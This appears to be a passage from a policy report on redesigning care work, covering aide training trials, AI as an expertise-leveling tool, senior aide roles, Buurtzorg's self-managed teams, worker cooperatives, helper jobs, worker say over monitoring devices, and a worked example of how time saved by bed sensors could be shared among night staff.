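Providers get the additional ¥7,000 for taking part, whether or not the new methods save time. Homes that already had the equipment could collect it without changing anything, much as well-staffed homes did in Illinois. Care workers in the September survey had received an average rise of ¥10,135, including ordinary annual increments. That suggests either that many didn't get the full ¥17,000, or that some employers used the money to replace rises they would have given anyway. The health ministry could find out by comparing pay, hours and turnover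 at providers that qualified for the additional money and similar providers that did not.

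## Trials and cases of redesigned care jobs

Japan now pays some care workers more when their employers adopt new methods, even if the work stays the same. Some projects have tried to change the work, for example by teaching aides to spot illness, letting teams manage themselves or hiring assistants to do the cleaning.

### Training aides to notice illness

Home health aides may spend hours a day with a client, so they are often the first to notice swollen ankles or shortness of breath, which can mean heart failure is getting worse. In *Home Health Aides Caring for Adults With Heart Failure*, Sterling, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) tested whether training and a quicker way to reach a nurse would help aides act on such signs. The 90-day pilot involved 102 aides from one large New York agency. The researchers offered all of them a 90-minute online course and randomly chose 52 to also use an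 app for messaging a nurse.

Aides with the app typically scored 6 out of 15 on a knowledge test before the course. Their scores were 1.6 points higher after the course and 1.0 point higher after 90 days. The app itself made no measurable difference to knowledge or confidence. Because the researchers offered everyone the course, the trial can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of taking the same test again.

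The app may have reduced unnecessary emergency calls. Among aides with the app, the share who said they had made a preventable 911 call fell from 51% to 34%, while among the other aides it rose from 42% to 54%. These figures seem to refer to calls that aides could have avoided by reaching the client's doctor, but the app connected them with nurses. The question also didn't specify a time period, so an aide who had ever made such a call could truthfully say so both times. Only 26 aides replied to the nurse's first message, and 11 used the app regularly.

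Clients of aides with the app made fewer emergency visits than clients in the other group (9 vs. 15) but had more hospital stays (4 vs. 2). These numbers are too small to show an effect. The trial didn't measure pay. *Empowering Home Health Aides* (Vergez, Mitlak and colleagues, 2025) found no significant rise in job satisfaction among the same aides.

A trial in 11 Australian care homes was less encouraging. *The impact of a multi-component hospital avoidance programme in residential aged care* describes training for all nurses and care workers, along with diagnostic equipment and decision-making tools. Residents spent 27% more days in hospital, but the confidence interval ran from 7% fewer to 74% more, so the increase could be due to chance. Staff who notice more illness may also be right to send more people to hospital.

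Earlier results from California were better, but the studies were weaker. KFF Health News' *Teaching In-Home Caregivers Seems To Pay Off* reports on a pilot that trained nearly 6,000 aides in three counties. Clients were less likely to need hospital care afterwards, but this finding came from only one county. Healthforce Center at UCSF's *Training Home Care Workers Reduces Emergency Room Service Utilization* summarises a study that compared clients whose aides had completed 16 weeks of training with clients whose aides had not. Aides who finish such a long course may be unusually committed, so their clients might have done better even without the training.

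*Evaluating the Impact of Training for In-Home Supportive Services (IHSS) Workers* (Autor, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2025) sets out a larger trial that avoids this problem. California's IHSS programme has more than 720,000 aides, who are chosen by their clients. It requires no training and places few limits on what aides may do. In San Bernardino County, a lottery decides which applicants get a 30-hour online course. The main outcome is how often their clients visit an emergency department over the following year, and the researchers will also track the aides' hours and earnings. The trial's public registration, *Evaluating the Impact of Training for IHSS Workers* (2023), lists a planned enrolment of 2,500 aides and an end date of June 2027.

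Autor and colleagues suggest that if the course has no effect, training requirements in other states may be keeping people out of care jobs for no benefit. But the course covers subjects such as nutrition, infection control and safe lifting, and leaves out injections and wound care. Finding no effect would therefore provide little evidence about whether aides could take over nurses' tasks.

### Whether expert tasks bring expert pay

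AI, as well as training, might help aides take on more expert work. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) argues that AI could help people without elite qualifications make decisions now reserved for professionals such as doctors, though he presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. In home care, software might help an aide judge whether a client who has gained two kilos since Monday needs to see a doctor today.

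Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, are less sure that workers would gain overall. They call such tools "expertise-leveling" and give the example of the blood oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. These tools let more people do a skilled task, but those who already did it face more competition. In their view, only technologies that create new kinds of expert work are unambiguously good for workers.

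They also argue that expertise raises pay only if it is scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, while controllers need years of training. By this reasoning, a 90-minute course on heart failure won't raise an aide's pay much, even if it prevents many hospital visits.

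The economist Dani Rodrik applies a similar argument to long-term care in a paper for The Hamilton Project (2022). He draws on research by Paul Osterman, who points out that American home aides are often not allowed to change a bandage or give eye drops. Osterman identifies three ways to improve care jobs: legal standards, higher public fees and higher productivity. Rodrik considers productivity the most reliable. Aides would get more training, more discretion and better digital tools, and savings from lower turnover and fewer hospital stays would fund higher pay.

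When a home care client avoids a hospital stay, most of the saving goes to whoever pays the hospital, while the home care agency keeps only the fees it would have lost while the client was away. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid could set payments for care that professionals other than doctors provide with AI. Aides would benefit if those payments covered their work too and agencies had to pass the money on.

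Licensing rules also determine which tasks aides may do. Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to loosen these rules, and note that the American Medical Association has resisted wider powers for nurse practitioners for decades. Nurses might resist wider powers for aides for similar reasons, or because they worry about liability. In England, a nurse who delegates a task remains accountable for the decision to delegate, and the care worker is responsible for doing the task as taught. If software classifies a client's swelling as safe to leave until Monday, it is less clear who made the decision.

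Pay has not clearly risen where care workers already do more clinical work. Care workers in England often carry out delegated healthcare tasks, yet experience adds only pennies to their hourly pay. California lets aides in its In-Home Supportive Services program give injections and dress wounds under certain conditions, but the hourly rate in San Bernardino was $16, the state minimum wage in 2024. Many of these aides do no clinical work, and about 60% care for relatives, so this isn't a rate specifically for expert work. But it suggests that removing restrictions on what aides can do won't raise their pay if the payer has a single rate for everyone.

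### Senior aides in Wisconsin and New York

A formal promotion ties pay to skill more directly. *Advancing Care, Advancing Careers* (Scales and Dieppa Colo, 2025) describes a senior-aide role that PHI designed and tested with two Wisconsin home care agencies. Six aides took 32 hours of training and started in the role in October 2023. They spent 50% to 60% of their time visiting clients with complex needs, coaching other aides and reporting changes to the rest of the care team. They spent the rest of their time on ordinary care.

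One agency paid them $20 to $23 an hour, compared with a starting wage of $16, and the other paid $17, compared with $15. Four of the first six already worked for the agencies, so some may have earned more than the starting wage before their promotion.

The agencies couldn't bill anyone for the hours that aides spent in the senior role, so without outside funding, the role depends on an agency's willingness to pay for those hours itself. At $21.50 an hour and 22 such hours a week, each senior aide would cost an agency about $25,000 a year in wages. By the end of the project, the organisation that managed the clients' Medicaid care had indicated that it might cover these hours for new clients.

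PHI evaluated its own project, and most of the evidence comes from interviews with 15 people, five of them senior aides. Those interviewed were positive about the senior aide role, but the figures on hospital use were inconclusive. Three of the four senior aides at one agency left within the first three months.

The aides' new skills had limited value when clinicians ignored what they reported. One senior aide noticed discoloured skin on a client's leg, suspected cellulitis, a skin infection, and took the client to a doctor, who sent the client home. Two days later, an emergency department diagnosed cellulitis. The aides also had no access to medical records, so they might not know that a client had asked not to be resuscitated.

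An earlier version of the role in New York had eight full-time senior aides, who earned 60% more than entry-level aides. PHI reports that emergency visits fell by 8% from the previous year, but without a comparison group, it is impossible to say whether the aides were responsible. A role like this also improves few jobs directly. In Wisconsin, there were six senior posts for about 200 home care workers.

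### Self-managed teams

The Dutch home care organisation Buurtzorg, founded in 2006 by the nurse Jos de Blok, lets its care teams manage their own work. Each team has up to 12 nurses and nursing assistants, who serve one neighbourhood and organise their own schedules, recruitment and client visits. They can call on a coach but have no manager. Nurses often wash and dress clients themselves, which gives them a chance to notice illness and teach clients to do more on their own.

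Nurses cost more per hour than assistants, so this arrangement saves money only if clients need fewer hours or the organisation spends less on management. Supporters often say that Buurtzorg spends 8% of its income on overheads, compared with 25% at other Dutch providers. On those figures, Buurtzorg has €92 of every €100 left for care, 23% more than the €75 left at other providers. A 2015 analysis by the consultancy KPMG found that Buurtzorg's home care was cheaper than average after adjusting for differences between clients. But when the analysis included hospital, nursing home and doctors' costs, the total per client was about average.

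Nurses who want to run their own team are more likely to join Buurtzorg, so its staff may be unusually motivated. A national collective agreement sets pay scales for Dutch home care, so self-management doesn't by itself raise anyone's pay rate. Most of the evidence is also about nurses, who have more training and bargaining power than care workers.

Nurses in London have tried similar teams in the National Health Service. Patients and nurses generally liked the continuity, but the teams still had to work within the service's management and computer systems. English home care companies would face a further obstacle where councils buy care by the minute. A self-managed team could decide who visits a client, but it could not vary the length of visits from day to day.

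### Agencies owned by their workers

Worker cooperatives give staff a share in ownership. In American home care cooperatives, aides help shape training and financial management, according to The Nation (2026). *New report shows putting caregivers and clients first isn’t just good values*, from NCBA CLUSA, a trade body for cooperatives, compares these cooperatives with the rest of the industry in 2024.

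| | Cooperatives | Home care industry |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay | $18.21 | $16.18 |
| Annual turnover of aides | 38% | 75% |

Lower turnover could pay for some of the higher wages. An agency with 100 aides would have 37 fewer departures a year at the cooperatives' turnover rate. If each aide worked 1,500 hours a year, paying them all $2 more an hour would cost $300,000. Each avoided departure would have to save about $8,000 to cover the raise. Cooperatives also have no outside owners to pay, though most still depend on the same public fees as other agencies.

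UCLA Health reports a study in which cooperative members described more respect, control and support than aides at traditional agencies. These may be reasons aides stay, but cooperatives may also attract or choose different people. A second study summarised by UCLA Health lists selective hiring of high-performing workers among the reasons for better care at cooperatives, alongside training, workers' input into care plans and the motivation of ownership. If cooperatives hire the aides who were least likely to quit, turnover at other agencies may be higher, and converting every agency into a cooperative wouldn't halve overall turnover.

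Researchers could separate these explanations by following agencies that convert to worker ownership and keep most of their staff. If aides hired before the conversion then stayed longer than aides at similar agencies, selective hiring couldn't explain the difference.

### Assistants for cleaning and meals

Buurtzorg's nurses do basic care as well as clinical work, while the care homes in Japan's government trials had helpers take over cleaning, bed-making and meals. Mie Prefecture began recruiting healthy older people for such jobs in 2015, and other prefectures later ran similar schemes.

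Replacing care workers with helpers saves only a modest amount on wages. In 2017, Japanese care workers earned an average of ¥965 an hour, ¥117 above the average minimum wage. A home that replaced two full-time care workers with minimum-wage helpers for the same combined 80 hours a week would have saved about ¥9,400 a week, or 12%. The main advantage is a larger pool of applicants, since someone who can't lift residents, such as a retired person with a bad back, may be willing to set tables.

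The helpers' jobs are likely to stay poorly paid. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about Amazon, which created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Much of this work was new, but it paid little because many people could learn it quickly.

Care workers may also lose lighter tasks, such as folding towels, which can be a rest after lifting someone. In the twelve-home trial, most of the freed time went to direct care and hardly any to breaks, and some staff found their work less rewarding. A home could reduce this risk by letting care workers keep some lighter tasks or adding part of the freed time to their breaks.

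A helper's job could also lead to a better one if the employer paid for training and guaranteed an interview for the next care post. Someone could then start with meals and move on to personal care when ready. Without that route, the home has added a lower-paid tier of workers below care workers who already earn little.

### A say over devices and data

German law gives some care workers a say before their employer introduces a device. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, to introduce equipment that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A bed sensor that records how long staff take to answer an alarm would probably count. The council could insist that managers see only averages for the whole floor, or that nobody uses response times to discipline staff. It also has a say over when shifts and breaks start and end.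 If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

Many workplaces have no works council, however, and church-run care homes, which are common in Germany, follow separate rules. The law also generally leaves staffing levels to the employer. A works council could protect a night worker's break but might not be able to stop the home from cutting the job of the colleague who covers that break.

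In the EU and the UK, data protection law lets workers request copies of the personal data their employer holds, including clock-in records that could prove unpaid travel time. It doesn't let them decide what the employer collects. A newer EU law on platform work, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026, restricts automated monitoring of people who find work through apps and gives them a right to human review of important decisions. It could cover aides who get shifts through a platform, but most care workers have ordinary employers.

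Green and colleagues propose giving aides control over how others interpret information about their work. An aide could then add the reason for a slow response to an alarm. Acemoglu and colleagues also want safety rules that limit intrusive monitoring and the use of untested AI where it could put workers at risk.

Unions may help workers get such terms. UCLA Health's *Unions play key role in keeping direct care workers in the workforce* describes a study that linked unionisation to lower turnover at both for-profit and non-profit employers. Unionised employers may also differ in other ways that affect turnover, and the link doesn't show whether workers stayed because of pay, job security or a say over their work.

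Public buyers of care can also set conditions. British councils that sign the Ethical Care Charter, which the union Unison launched in 2012, agree to standards such as paid travel time for home care workers. A council could also require companies to give aides access to their own data, consult them before buying an app and report how any time it saves is used.

None of these rules gives staff a fixed share of the time a device saves, though the higher level of Japan's productivity supplement comes closer. To qualify, a home must show that its care workers work fewer total hours and less overtime, that they take at least as much annual leave as before, and that residents are no worse off. This discourages homes from using sensors simply to work their staff harder. But workers on hourly pay earn less when their hours fall, unless the employer raises the rate.

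### Forty minutes a night

If a nursing home has two care workers on duty each night for ten hours, and bed sensors save each of them 40 minutes a night, the sensors save 9 hours and 20 minutes a week, almost one full shift. The assumed 40 minutes is more than twice the 17-minute saving on rounds suggested by Japan's comparison of facilities with and without sensors.

The first home uses the time for 20 minutes of rest and 20 minutes of conversation with residents who can't sleep. The second drops one of the 14 shifts. The third also drops a shift, but divides the money saved among the remaining night staff. The results below use the English median of £12.60 an hour and exclude night premiums and the cost of the sensors.

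| | Rest and conversation | Cut a shift | Raise pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid night hours a week | 140 | 130 | 130 |
| Hourly pay | £12.60 | £12.60 | £13.57 |
| Weekly wage bill for nights | £1,764 | £1,638 | £1,764 |
| Nights a week with one worker | None | One | One |

The third home can raise pay by 97p an hour only because it cuts the shift. In both homes that cut a shift, a worker loses £126 a week unless the shift was vacant or they get other hours.

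The remaining worker has a much harder night. The sensors save 80 of the two workers' 1,200 paid minutes, but dropping one shift removes 600. The time saved on the other six nights doesn't help a worker who is alone on Sunday when two residents need the toilet.

The home could not cut the shift if it were required to have two workers every night. Japan's relaxed rule would allow the cut in a home with 26 to 60 residents that met the safety conditions, because 13 night shifts a week average 1.86 workers a night, above the minimum of 1.6.

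A staffing rule can keep both workers on duty without guaranteeing that they get to rest. The first home would need a works agreement or employment contract that protected the 20-minute break and stopped managers from assigning laundry during it. In the third home, the owner could keep the £126 unless a collective agreement or a condition attached to the public fee reserved it for wages.

Another contract could raise hourly pay without reducing anyone's income. The home could shorten each shift by 40 minutes and still pay for ten hours, which would raise the effective rate by 7% to £13.50. One worker could start 40 minutes late and the other could leave 40 minutes early, so each would be alone for 40 minutes a night.

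The home would save nothing on wages this way, whereas cutting the shift would save £6,552 a year. But the Joseph Rowntree Foundation puts the cost of a care worker vacancy at £9,282. If even one worker a year stayed because of the shorter nights, the home could save more than it would by cutting the shift.
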